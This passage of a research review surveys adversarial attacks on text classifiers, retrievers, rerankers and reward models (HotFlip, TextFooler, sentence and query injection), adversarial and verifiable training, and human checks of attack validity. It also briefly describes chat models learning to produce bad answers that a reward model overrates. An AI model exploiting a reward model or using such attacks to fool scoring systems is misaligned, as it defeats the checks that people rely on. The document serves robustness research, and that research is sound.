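In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) filled in a much larger grid, but for models that give each text a score instead of a label. They trained retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search query; rerankers, which put those passages in a better order; and reward models, which score the answers of chat models. The retrievers are BERT-sized networks, while the rerankers started as the generative model Qwen3-0.6B and the reward models as Llama-3.2-3B, also a generative model.

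The editing attacks succeed when an irrelevant passage reaches first place or a bad answer outscores a good one. Performance on ordinary text is the quality of the ranking or the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, and neither measure is comparable with label accuracy.

Tamber and colleagues used five attacks:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words.
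- HotFlip swaps replace tokens by following the gradient.
- Masked-model swaps take replacements from a masked language model.
- Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence to a good text, and succeeds if the score rises.
- Query injection, which applies only to retrievers and rerankers, pastes the search query into an irrelevant passage.

The editing attacks take up to 512 steps, with 256 candidates per step, and don't have to preserve meaning. In one example, a passage about trees ranked first for a query about caffeine after 40 token swaps.

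For training on simple edits, HotFlip swaps or injected sentences, Tamber and colleagues made one altered copy $x'$ of each text with a single change and penalised any rise in the score $s$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

The weight $w$ sets the training strength. For PGD, the size of the perturbation does. They tried weak, medium and strong settings, and also trained models to give paraphrases of a text the same score. Attack success rates in per cent for the reward models at medium strength were:

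| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection | Accuracy on ordinary answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| HotFlip | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| PGD | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 63.3 |
| Injection | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 | 62.7 |
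| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

HotFlip training carried over well to simple edits. At the strong setting, simple edits succeeded 30.3% of the time against the HotFlip-trained reward model and 29.7% of the time against the model trained on simple edits. Masked-model swaps still succeeded 89.7% of the time against the HotFlip-trained model and 95.0% of the time against the model trained on simple edits.

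The retriever showed no such transfer. After strong HotFlip training, simple edits still succeeded in 99.0% of cases and HotFlip swaps in 100%. The retriever and the reward model differ in size, task and pretraining, so the reason is unclear.

Tamber and colleagues summarise transfer with rank correlations between training strength and the number of changes an attack needs. These correlations measure how consistently robustness rises with training strength, but not how much it rises. For the retriever, the correlation between the strength of training on simple edits and resistance to HotFlip swaps is 0.87, but the average number of swaps needed rose only from 16 to 24, and the attack always succeeded.

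Training the reranker on injection attacks did not protect it against editing attacks. It cut the success rate of sentence injection from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of simple edits rose from 94.2% to 96.2%, and that of HotFlip swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%.

Tamber and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce performance on ordinary text and often improves it. Part of their evidence is circular, because they chose the medium strength for its low loss on clean validation data, the lowest of any setting. Their separate benchmarks are more informative: the largest drop in average performance across all models and strengths was 0.7 points, and several models improved by about a point.

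This drop in performance is smaller than in most experiments with label classifiers. One possible reason is that the penalty applies only when an alteration raises the score, whereas TRADES penalises any change in the output. The training is also mild because it makes only one change to each text.

The protection from training is mild enough that a strong search can overcome it. Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever with simple edits before and after strong training on those edits. When the attack was limited to at most 128 steps and fewer candidates, training reduced its success rate from 72.2% to 9.3%. With the full budget, training reduced the rate only from 99.7% to 78.0%.

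### Training on several attacks at once

For the combined training in the last row of the table, Tamber and colleagues altered each text with a randomly chosen simple edit, HotFlip swap or injection, and also applied PGD to every text. The resulting reward model resisted simple edits and HotFlip swaps better than the models trained on either attack alone. It lost 0.4 points on ordinary answer pairs, while combined training raised average performance by 0.7 points for the retriever and 0.9 for the reranker.

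With the reranker, training on several attacks weakened the protection against some of them. HotFlip swaps succeeded against the combined model in 94.5% of cases and against the HotFlip-trained model in 88.3%. For simple edits, the figures were 80.8% and 75.6%.

Tamber and colleagues also tested the reward models on an attack that none of the training methods had imitated. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chat model learns to write answers that a reward model scores highly, so it can learn to give bad answers that the reward model overrates. They trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, once with a standard reward model and once with a combined one. Another language model compared the answers and preferred those from the model trained with the combined reward model in 46% of cases, and the others in 40% to 43%, depending on a training setting. The rest were ties. The advantage is small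 but statistically significant.

#### Arabic classifiers

Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, trained five BERT-like models to label tweets as positive or negative, then tested them with six attacks before and after adversarial training. The averages over the five models, calculated from their figures, are:

| Attack | What it changes | Accuracy under attack, before (%) | Accuracy under attack, after (%) |
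|---|---|---|---|
| Diacritics | Adds vowel marks | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Visual | Swaps letters that look alike | 44.8 | 56.2 |
| Phonetic | Respells words as in another dialect | 79.4 | 87.7 |
| Masked model | Swaps important words | 61.9 | 81.4 |
| Conjunctions | Swaps conjunctions | 69.0 | 78.4 |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites the sentence | 17.8 | 58.2 |

Clean accuracy fell by about one to two points, and training took 25% to 40% longer. Some models remained very weak against character changes. AraBERT, which had 94% clean accuracy, reached only 22.6% under the diacritics attack and 20.9% under the visual attack after training.

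These results don't measure transfer, because Alajmi and colleagues held out no attack and do not state which attacks went into the training data. The large gain on paraphrases also calls for caution, because that attack uses the same rewritten sentences for every model, while the word attacks adapt their targets to each model.

#### German hate-speech classifiers

*White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German* (Khan, Shahid and Singh, 2022) tested a word attack and a character attack on two classifiers. The character attack succeeded on 73.1% of texts in one dataset and 93.5% in the other, while the word attack succeeded on 4.0% and 49.8%. The word attack had to keep each sentence very similar to the original, as measured by a separate model, so stricter rules explain part of the gap.

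Khan and colleagues then built two defences against the character attack. The first was a form of data augmentation that added attacked texts to the training data under an extra label, "abstain", so that the classifier would learn to decline to judge them. The second replaced each unfamiliar word with the most similarly spelled word from the training data. Abstaining reduced the attack's success rate to 1.0% and 11.1%, and spelling repair reduced it to 9.5% and 5.3%.

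Neither defence was originally tested against the word attack, and no clean accuracy was published for the defended models, so the low attack success rates can't show how useful those classifiers were. A classifier that abstains also leaves the attacked message for someone else to judge, which may suit a moderation team but not an automatic filter. There seems to be no later test of either defence on word attacks.

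### Why protection may not carry over

One explanation is that training on character attacks mostly teaches the network to handle word fragments created by the tokenizer, which word attacks rarely produce. The two kinds of attack may also place altered texts in different regions of the embedding space. Training makes the classifier's output more stable near the training examples, but another attack can move the text in a direction those examples don't cover.

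Both explanations are plausible, but these studies do not directly support either. None of them measured where the altered texts lie in the embedding space or repeated a transfer test with a different tokenizer.

Some results also fit poorly with a strict version of either explanation. HotFlip training protected the reward models against simple edits, although the two attacks generally produce different tokens. The overlap may be larger than it seems, because HotFlip can pick word fragments as replacements and simple edits include changes to whole words. FAT's gradient step has a total length of only 0.2 across all the embeddings in a text and leads to points that match no real text, but FAT still helped against attacks that replace whole embeddings. Training can therefore help without including the exact points that an attacker will use.

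The evidence is firmer for two practical causes. Protection shrinks when attackers use different substitute words, as in the experiments that Yang and colleagues cite, and when they search longer, as Tamber and colleagues measured. A defence can therefore seem to fail against a new attack partly because that attack searches longer.

### Large generative models as classifiers

Several studies have attacked generative models used as classifiers. Turbal and colleagues trained BERT, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2B (2 billion) to detect biased text, without using attacked examples. Averaged over three tasks and two word attacks, the attack success rate on texts the model had classified correctly was 50% for Phi-2, 56% for Gemma and 47% for BERT. The two larger models were no more robust than BERT, though Turbal and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters in them.

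In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained larger generative models on attacks. They used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion, and replaced each model's output layer so that the model produced a label. The largest models correctly classified at least 99% of emails as spam or not spam, and at least 95% of film reviews.

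Their attacks add a short string of tokens to the end of the text without changing the original. One of them, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens for each text. Against models without adversarial training, its success rate on film reviews fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million parameters.

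During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation than smaller models to become robust. Their robustness also often carried over better to a new type of attack. At every size tested, the attack success rate rose when attacker and defender both doubled their computation.

These results show that a large classifier's protection can carry over to attacks it was not trained on, but added strings of tokens are a different threat from synonyms and typos. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a large generative classifier on word attacks and tests it on character attacks, or the reverse.

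## Human checks of whether attacks keep the meaning

An attack succeeds only if the original label is still correct for the altered sentence. If an edit turns a good review into a bad one, a classifier that changes its answer is right, and counting the change as an error makes the classifier look weaker than it is. Researchers check for such edits by asking people to judge the altered sentences.

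### Measured and valid success rates

Suppose a classifier labels 100 sentences correctly and an attack flips 60 of them. The measured attack success rate is 60%. People then read the 60 altered sentences and decide that 24 of them deserve the new label. Only 36 flips are errors, so the valid attack success rate is 36%. In general,

$$\text{valid ASR} = \text{ASR} \times v$$

where $v$ is the share of successful attacks that keep the correct label, here 36/60 or 60%. If clean accuracy is 90%, the correction raises robust accuracy from 36% to 57.6%.

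A careful attacker might do better than 36%, because most attacks stop at the first change that fools the classifier. For the 24 invalid sentences, a longer search might have found a change that also keeps the label.

Searching for the most damaging change also favours changes that alter the meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" lowers the score for "positive" more than replacing it with most synonyms would, because the classifier has learned what the words mean for the task. Against a perfect classifier, every successful attack would change the meaning, however high the measured success rate was.

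### TextFooler under stricter limits

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues, the group behind TextAttack, tested whether word attacks keep the meaning. They collected reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT and reviews that GeneticAttack, an attack from 2018, had altered to fool an LSTM. For each attack and dataset, they picked 100 successful examples at random, and ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged each one. The workers saw the original and altered versions side by side and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

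The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed as a minimum. In one example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer. Morris and colleagues warn against asking how "similar" two passages are, as some earlier studies did, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words.

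They then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. The embeddings of the old and new word must have a similarity of at least 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler, and the embeddings of the original and altered passages must have a similarity of at least 0.98. They chose both thresholds from human ratings. A grammar checker also rejects any change that introduces an error.

| Dataset | Meaning kept, TextFooler (1–5) | Meaning kept, TFAdjusted (1–5) | Attack success, TextFooler (%) | Attack success, TFAdjusted (%) |
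|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |

A weak search does not explain the drop. With the same strict limits, GeneticAttack's search method used over 160 times as many queries on MR and succeeded on only 12.0% of sentences. Removing the word limit raised TFAdjusted's success rate on MR the most, to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence limit and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

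Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. But an attack can count as valid without preserving meaning, because a change in meaning doesn't always change the label. For example, replacing "slow" with "tedious" in a negative film review changes the meaning, but the review is still negative.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

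In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked people directly for the label. They recruited 378 adults, 200 through the paid survey platform Prolific and the rest through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. They ran nine word attacks on DistilBERT classifiers trained on IMDB, MR and Yelp, using texts of at most 50 words.

Each participant read five altered and five unaltered texts in random order. They labelled each text positive or negative, rated how clear its meaning was, and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared four other altered texts with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well each one kept the original meaning. In the table, PSO is the particle-swarm attack of Zang and colleagues, and embedding neighbours are words with nearby embeddings.

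| Attack | Source of substitutes | Given the original label (%) | Meaning kept (1–4) | Judged computer-altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4 | 1.70 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4 | 1.70 | 55.9 |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5 | 1.99 | 68.5 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1 | 2.07 | 63.9 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 | 2.09 | 65.5 |
| FGA | Embedding neighbours | 84.2 | 2.67 | 46.5 |
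| TextFooler | Embedding neighbours | 85.9 | 2.47 | 61.5 |
| Kuleshov | Embedding neighbours | 86.8 | 2.09 | 63.9 |
| IGA | Embedding neighbours | 87.5 | 2.58 | 59.1 |
| Unaltered texts | | 88.8 | | 21.4 |

Across all nine attacks, participants gave 71.9% of the altered texts their original label. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put the other 28.1% in a different class. That overstates the effect of the attacks. Participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28.1 percentage points.

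How accurately people label attacked texts seems to depend heavily on where the substitute words come from. Participants labelled texts from the four attacks that use embedding neighbours almost as accurately as unaltered texts, and the differences were not statistically significant. They did little better than guessing on texts from BAE and CLARE, which take their words from a masked language model.

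TextFooler therefore appears much better at keeping the correct label than at keeping the meaning. If 86% of its successful attacks keep the correct label, its 86.6% success rate on MR becomes a valid rate of roughly 74%, compared with 10.6% for TFAdjusted. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different classifiers and samples. Still, TFAdjusted's strict limits probably reject many changes that cause real errors.

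Participants also judged that 60.3% of the altered texts had been changed by a computer. An unnatural look matters for a phishing email, which has to convince its reader, but an unnatural sentence can still be a valid test of a classifier.

A coding mistake may explain one of the study's findings about naturalness. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants suspected texts with grammar errors less often than texts without them (44.6% compared with 73.0%). But participants were asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means it has no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, participants actually suspected texts with errors more often, which is much less surprising.

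### What the 56.5% measures

Abad Rocamora and colleagues support their case for character attacks by citing Hou and colleagues for the claim that 56.5% of TextGrad's attacks change the meaning of the sentence. Hou and colleagues actually measured how often people's sentiment labels for the altered sentences matched the original labels. In what they call a preliminary evaluation, they took 100 SST-2 sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had successfully attacked, shuffled the 200 altered versions, and asked four annotators to mark each one as positive or negative without seeing the correct label. On average, the annotators' answers matched the original label for 43.5% of TextGrad's sentences and 39.75% of BAE's.

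The 56.5% figure (100 minus 43.5) is the average share of successfully attacked sentences that an annotator labeled with a different sentiment from the dataset's. Annotators were not asked whether the meaning had changed.

The figure has several weaknesses as a measure of invalid attacks:

- The annotators had no "unclear" option, so they had to guess when a sentence made no sense. Guessing alone would produce a mismatch of about 50%.
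- The paper mentions no unaltered sentences for comparison. Some of the mismatch would probably have occurred without any attack, as it did in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues.
- With only 100 sentences, the figure is uncertain by about ten points either way.

Even so, TextGrad's measured success rate of 93.5% against BERT on SST-2 falls to a valid rate of about 41% when multiplied by 43.5%. All three human studies used attacks on models from before 2021, and there seems to be no comparable study for models from 2025 or later.

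### Automatic filters and where they fail

Asking people is too slow for a search that tries hundreds of changes per sentence, so most word attacks use automatic filters. The usual filter turns the original and the altered sentence into embeddings $u$ and $v$ and computes their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The attack rejects any change that lowers it below a threshold. The same formula works for single words. For embeddings of length 1, $\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so setting a minimum similarity also sets a maximum distance. Raising the word threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, as TFAdjusted does, reduces the largest allowed distance from 1 to about 0.45.

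Sentence similarity can miss a reversed opinion because the two sentences still share nearly all their words. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked BERT on SST-2, the average similarity was 0.83 for BAE and 0.82 for TextFooler. On news items, it was 0.97 for BAE and 0.84 for TextFooler. But participants in the 2023 study gave the original label to 55% of BAE's texts and 86% of TextFooler's. The comparison is loose because the texts and classifiers differed, but the similarity scores do not reflect such a gap.

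The filter can also penalise harmless changes. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the character attack DeepWordBug made 2.3 character edits on average and had a similarity score of 0.75, while TextFooler made 9.8 and had a score of 0.82. Many readers would still understand a sentence with a couple of typos, but the model that computes the similarity probably handles misspelt words poorly, much as the classifier does.

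Other filters also let flawed texts through. TextGrad replaced "charming" with "dangerous" despite its antonym filter. Limiting the number of changed words doesn't seem to help either, since Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and the share of correct labels. A grammatical sentence can mean the opposite of the original, and grammar checkers also miss errors that people notice. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants who saw both versions reported new errors in 40.6%.

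### Character attacks and real words

Character attacks arguably keep the meaning of a text, because readers can usually recognize the intended word in a misspelling such as "terrble". Morris and colleagues accept that these attacks keep the meaning as long as readers can correct the misspellings.

There is less human evidence on whether character attacks keep the meaning than there is for word attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character attacks out because people notice them easily and spelling checkers can undo them. Those are reasons to doubt that the attacks go unnoticed, but they don't show that the label changes. Their overview of earlier evaluations lists three human judges for HotFlip, none for DeepWordBug, and 297 for TextBugger, which mixes word and character changes.

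In their main experiments, Abad Rocamora and colleagues rely on edit distance and similarity scores to show that Charmer's sentences stay close to the originals. On SST-2, the average similarity was 0.90 for Charmer and 0.75 for TextGrad.

A small edit distance doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Changing one letter turns "The film is not good" into "The film is now good", which changes the correct label from negative to positive and leaves no typo for a reader to correct. "A bad film" and "a rad film" also differ by one letter. Other edits are borderline, such as Charmer's "%harming" for "charming", where the remaining letters spell "harming".

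Such edits are a small fraction of all possible edits, but a search for the most damaging one is likely to find them. The older rule against editing words under four letters would block both examples, and HotFlip's ban on creating known words probably would too. Charmer has neither rule, and there seems to be no published count of how many of its successful edits change the correct label, so its valid success rate is unknown.

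### Does invalidity explain the loss of accuracy?

Invalid attacks can damage training as well as evaluation. In the example with 100 sentences, adding the 60 altered sentences to the originals gives 160 training examples. If the altered sentences keep their old labels, 24 of the 160 labels (15%) are wrong. Training on these errors may make the classifier ignore words that determine the correct label, which would lower its accuracy on unaltered sentences.

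Morris and colleagues made the most direct comparison by adding successful attacks on MR training sentences to the 9,595 originals and training BERT for ten epochs, with five random starts for each version. TextFooler's examples lowered test accuracy slightly, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. But TextFooler supplied 7,382 examples and TFAdjusted only 825, so either the number of examples or their validity could explain the difference. Neither set made the model significantly more robust.

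Zang and colleagues compared equal numbers of attacked sentences with and without a manual check, but published no clean accuracy afterwards.

The results across attacks partly fit the explanation that invalid labels lower accuracy. Training on attacks that use a masked language model (TextGrad and A2T-MLM) lowered accuracy more than training on TextFooler or A2T, but those attacks are also stronger. Training on TextFooler still lowered BERT's accuracy by five points, although people label TextFooler's sentences almost as accurately as unaltered ones. Invalid labels are therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

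Hou and colleagues trained with a weaker version of TextGrad, and no one checked how many of the sentences it produced had the wrong label. The 56.5% doesn't measure this, because it comes from successful attacks at full strength.

Invalid substitutions therefore remain a proposed cause of the larger accuracy loss from word attacks. Researchers could test this by having people label which sentences from one attack are valid, training one model on the valid sentences and another on an equally large random sample of that attack's sentences, and comparing the models' clean accuracy. No one seems to have published that experiment.

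## Training with a mathematical guarantee

An attack tries only a small part of the changes its rules allow, so when it fails, a change it never tried may still fool the classifier. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a sentiment classifier that reads text one character at a time. The classifier correctly labelled "you've seen them a million times" negative, and the HotFlip attack could not change the label with up to three typos. However, changing "seen" to "sern" changes the label to positive.

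The rules let each of the sentence's 26 letters change to one neighbouring letter on the keyboard, which gives 26 texts with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three. "Sern" appears in one of the first 26. HotFlip missed it because it ranks typos by a gradient estimate, which can be wrong.

Running the classifier on all 2,951 texts would find every error, but exhaustive search soon takes too long. One sentence in the same test set has over 1.4 million variants. A verifier instead tries to prove that no allowed change can alter the label, and researchers can train classifiers so that these proofs succeed more often.

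### Four accuracies in order

As in the training objectives, $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is the set of texts that the attacker may turn $x$ into, here including $x$ itself. A classifier can meet four conditions on a sentence:

- **Verified:** a verifier has proved that the classifier gives the correct label to every text in $\mathcal{S}(x)$.
- **Exhaustive:** the classifier gives the correct label to every text in $\mathcal{S}(x)$, whether or not anyone can prove it.
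- **Robust under one attack:** the classifier gives the correct label to $x$ and to every text that the attack tries.
- **Clean:** the classifier gives the correct label to $x$.

Each condition implies the next. A valid proof leaves no exceptions in $\mathcal{S}(x)$, and a classifier that is right on the whole set is also right on the part that an attack tries. Every sentence that meets one condition therefore meets all those below it, and the shares of test sentences follow the same order:

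$$\text{verified} \;\le\; \text{exhaustive} \;\le\; \text{robust under one attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}$$

The order holds only if all four figures use the same test sentences and the same $\mathcal{S}(x)$. For example, verified accuracy against synonym swaps can be higher than robust accuracy under Charmer.

Exhaustive accuracy is the true robust accuracy. When exhaustive search takes too long, the true value lies between the accuracy measured under attack, which is too high if the attack misses errors, and the verified accuracy, which is too low if the verifier misses proofs.

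### Interval bound propagation

The most common way to prove robustness for small networks is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network in place of each single number. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, start with the embeddings of the allowed words. If $A_i$ is the set of words allowed at position $i$, and $\phi(w)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the embedding of word $w$, the limits are

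$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in A_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in A_i} \phi(w)_j$$

Together these intervals form a box that contains the embedding of every allowed word. (Other verifiers put a box around the embedding of a whole sentence.)

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds constants $b$. Its output is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at their lower limits and inputs with negative weights are at their upper limits. If $W^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones, the new limits are

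$$\ell' = W^+\ell + W^-u + b, \qquad u' = W^+u + W^-\ell + b$$

Many networks follow each linear layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so it can be applied to each limit separately:

$$\ell' = \max(0, \ell), \qquad u' = \max(0, u)$$

Repeating these steps gives limits on the final scores. If the lower limit for the correct label is above the upper limit for every other label, no allowed change can fool the classifier.

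Take a three-word review and a classifier that represents each word by a single number. The numbers are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the score is their sum minus 0.3, and a score above zero means "positive". The original review scores 1.2. Suppose the allowed substitutes can move the three numbers within [0.5, 0.9], [0.1, 0.3] and [−0.2, 0.4]. The lowest possible score is

$$0.5 + 0.1 - 0.2 - 0.3 = 0.1$$

This is above zero, which proves that the classifier's label stays positive for every combination of substitutes. With ten substitutes per word, an exhaustive search would have to score 1,331 reviews.

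If the third word had a weight of −1 instead, the original review would score 0.4, and the lowest score, which uses the upper end of the third interval, would be 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1. The proof would correctly fail, because each end of these intervals belongs to an actual word, so an attacker could reach that score.

### Why a proof can fail without an attack

In deeper networks, the limits are usually wider than the range of values that actual texts can produce. Suppose two neurons both compute $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts the second from the first. The result is always 0, but IBP treats the first two neurons as independent, so it computes a lower limit of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper limit of 1 − 0 = 1.

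The box around the embeddings adds to the problem. If two synonyms have the embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), the smallest box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), where there may be no word. A classifier can be right about both synonyms and still fail the proof because of a point that matches no word.

These errors tend to grow from layer to layer, and IBP often proves almost nothing about normally trained networks. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network normally on IMDB film reviews, and IBP verified only 0.1% of the test reviews.

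### The worst-case loss

Because IBP is fast and uses simple arithmetic, its limits can be part of the training objective. Let $z$ be the scores for the original text. Let $\hat z$ combine the lower limit for the correct label with the upper limits for all the others. Huang and colleagues minimise

$$L = \kappa\, \ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\, \ell(\hat z, y)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\kappa$ sets how much weight clean text gets.

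No allowed text can have a higher loss than $\hat z$, so the second term is an upper limit on the worst loss, and reducing it guarantees that the true worst loss stays below a smaller limit. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst text an attack has found. This is only a lower limit, so texts the attack missed may still have a higher loss after training.

A common loss for two labels is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ for a positive review with score $s$. In the three-word example, this loss is 0.26 at the clean score of 1.2 and 0.64 at the lowest score of 0.1. The total loss is 0.26 with $\kappa = 1$ and 0.55 with $\kappa = 0.25$. Huang and colleagues start $\kappa$ at 1 and lower it steadily to 0.25, so the network first learns the task and then learns to keep its limits narrow.

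Jia and colleagues also start with tiny boxes around the original words and gradually enlarge them to full size. On IMDB development reviews, using full-size boxes from the start lowered the convolutional network's verified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6%. Giving the worst-case loss its full weight from the start raised it to 74.5%. At least in that experiment, growing the boxes gradually mattered more than mixing the losses gradually.

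### Four kinds of training on words and characters

Huang and colleagues compared this verifiable training with normal training, data augmentation and adversarial training, using both word and character changes. Augmentation added randomly altered texts, and adversarial training added texts found by HotFlip. Both methods weighted clean and altered text equally.

The classifiers were small convolutional networks. One took words as input and was attacked with synonym swaps from a paraphrase database. The others took characters as input and were attacked with typos from neighbouring keys. During training, the attacker could make up to three changes.

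Boxes alone don't suit this attacker. A box that allows a typo at any position also allows typos at every position at once. Huang and colleagues instead use a region whose corners are the original text and exaggerated versions of each single change. If $d_m$ is the shift in the embeddings that change $m$ causes, and the attacker has three changes, each corner lies at $x + 3d_m$. Any text with three changes lies inside, because it is the average of three corners:

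$$x + d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(x+3d_1) + (x+3d_2) + (x+3d_3)\big]$$

The first layer processes every corner, and the lowest and highest results become the intervals for the layers after it.

The tests allowed up to three changes on SST (film-review sentences) and up to two on AG's News. These limits made it possible to run the classifiers on every allowed text.

| Test | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, HotFlip (%) | Exhaustive accuracy (%) |
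|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| SST, characters | Augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| SST, characters | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| SST, characters | Verifiable | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| SST, words | Normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| SST, words | Augmentation | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| SST, words | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| SST, words | Verifiable | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
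| AG's News, characters | Normal | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| AG's News, characters | Augmentation | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| AG's News, characters | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AG's News, characters | Verifiable | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

For typos in film reviews, exhaustive search found an accuracy of 25.8% with adversarial training, compared with 73.1% with verifiable training. Under HotFlip alone, adversarial training looked slightly better, but HotFlip had missed an error on about two thirds of the sentences that seemed to resist it. As with the BERT model trained on TextFooler, testing with the training attack made the network look more robust than it was.

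The case for verifiable training is much weaker for synonyms. Compared with adversarial training, verifiable training had only 1.9 points higher exhaustive accuracy and 3.3 points lower clean accuracy. Someone who expected only these synonym swaps could reasonably prefer adversarial training.

Compared with normal training, verifiable training in the 2019 experiment lowered clean accuracy on SST by 5.6 points for character changes and 3.1 points for word changes. In the 2024 experiment with Charmer and TextGrad, training on word changes lowered clean accuracy more than training on character changes did. In both experiments, the larger drop came with the attack that had more possible variants. In 2019, a sentence had at most 5,136 variants with swapped words but up to 1,436,026 with typos, whereas in 2024 the word attack had far more possible texts than the character attack.

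Both results fit the earlier explanation that the loss of accuracy depends on the size of the set. But the 2019 word and character networks also had different inputs and embeddings. Verifiable training lowered accuracy on AG's News by only 1.9 points, although its longer texts allow more typos. AG's News has more training examples than SST, and a news topic usually depends on many words, so a single typo may matter less.

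Verification with IBP was also much faster than exhaustive search. On AG's News, exhaustive search needed up to 260,282 passes through the network for a single text. IBP needs two passes, one for each limit, plus running each individual change through the first layer.

IBP proved little about networks that were not trained to be verifiable. Counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms closer together, shrank the region. This raised the number of sentences that IBP could verify by up to 33.2% but slightly lowered clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and expected looser limits in deeper ones.

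### Replacing every word at once

Huang and colleagues trained networks to withstand a few synonym swaps, while Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word in the text at once. Each word has up to eight substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, and a language model filters out those that fit the sentence badly. Half of the IMDB reviews have at least $10^{31}$ allowed versions, too many to check one by one.

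Jia and colleagues extended IBP to multiplication and to softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. For a product of two intervals, for example, the bounds are the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. These extensions let IBP handle LSTMs and networks with attention, which compares words with one another.

The test attack was GeneticAttack, which combines and mutates a population of altered texts. The table gives robust accuracy under that attack, then verified accuracy, both in per cent. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

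| Dataset and network | Normal training | Augmentation | Verifiable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, average of word embeddings | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, sum of word embeddings | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

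The two figures are less than a point apart for the convolutional network with verifiable training. For the attention network with augmentation, they are 1.4% and 70.8%, and the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between them. The attention network's low verified accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how easy it is to fool.

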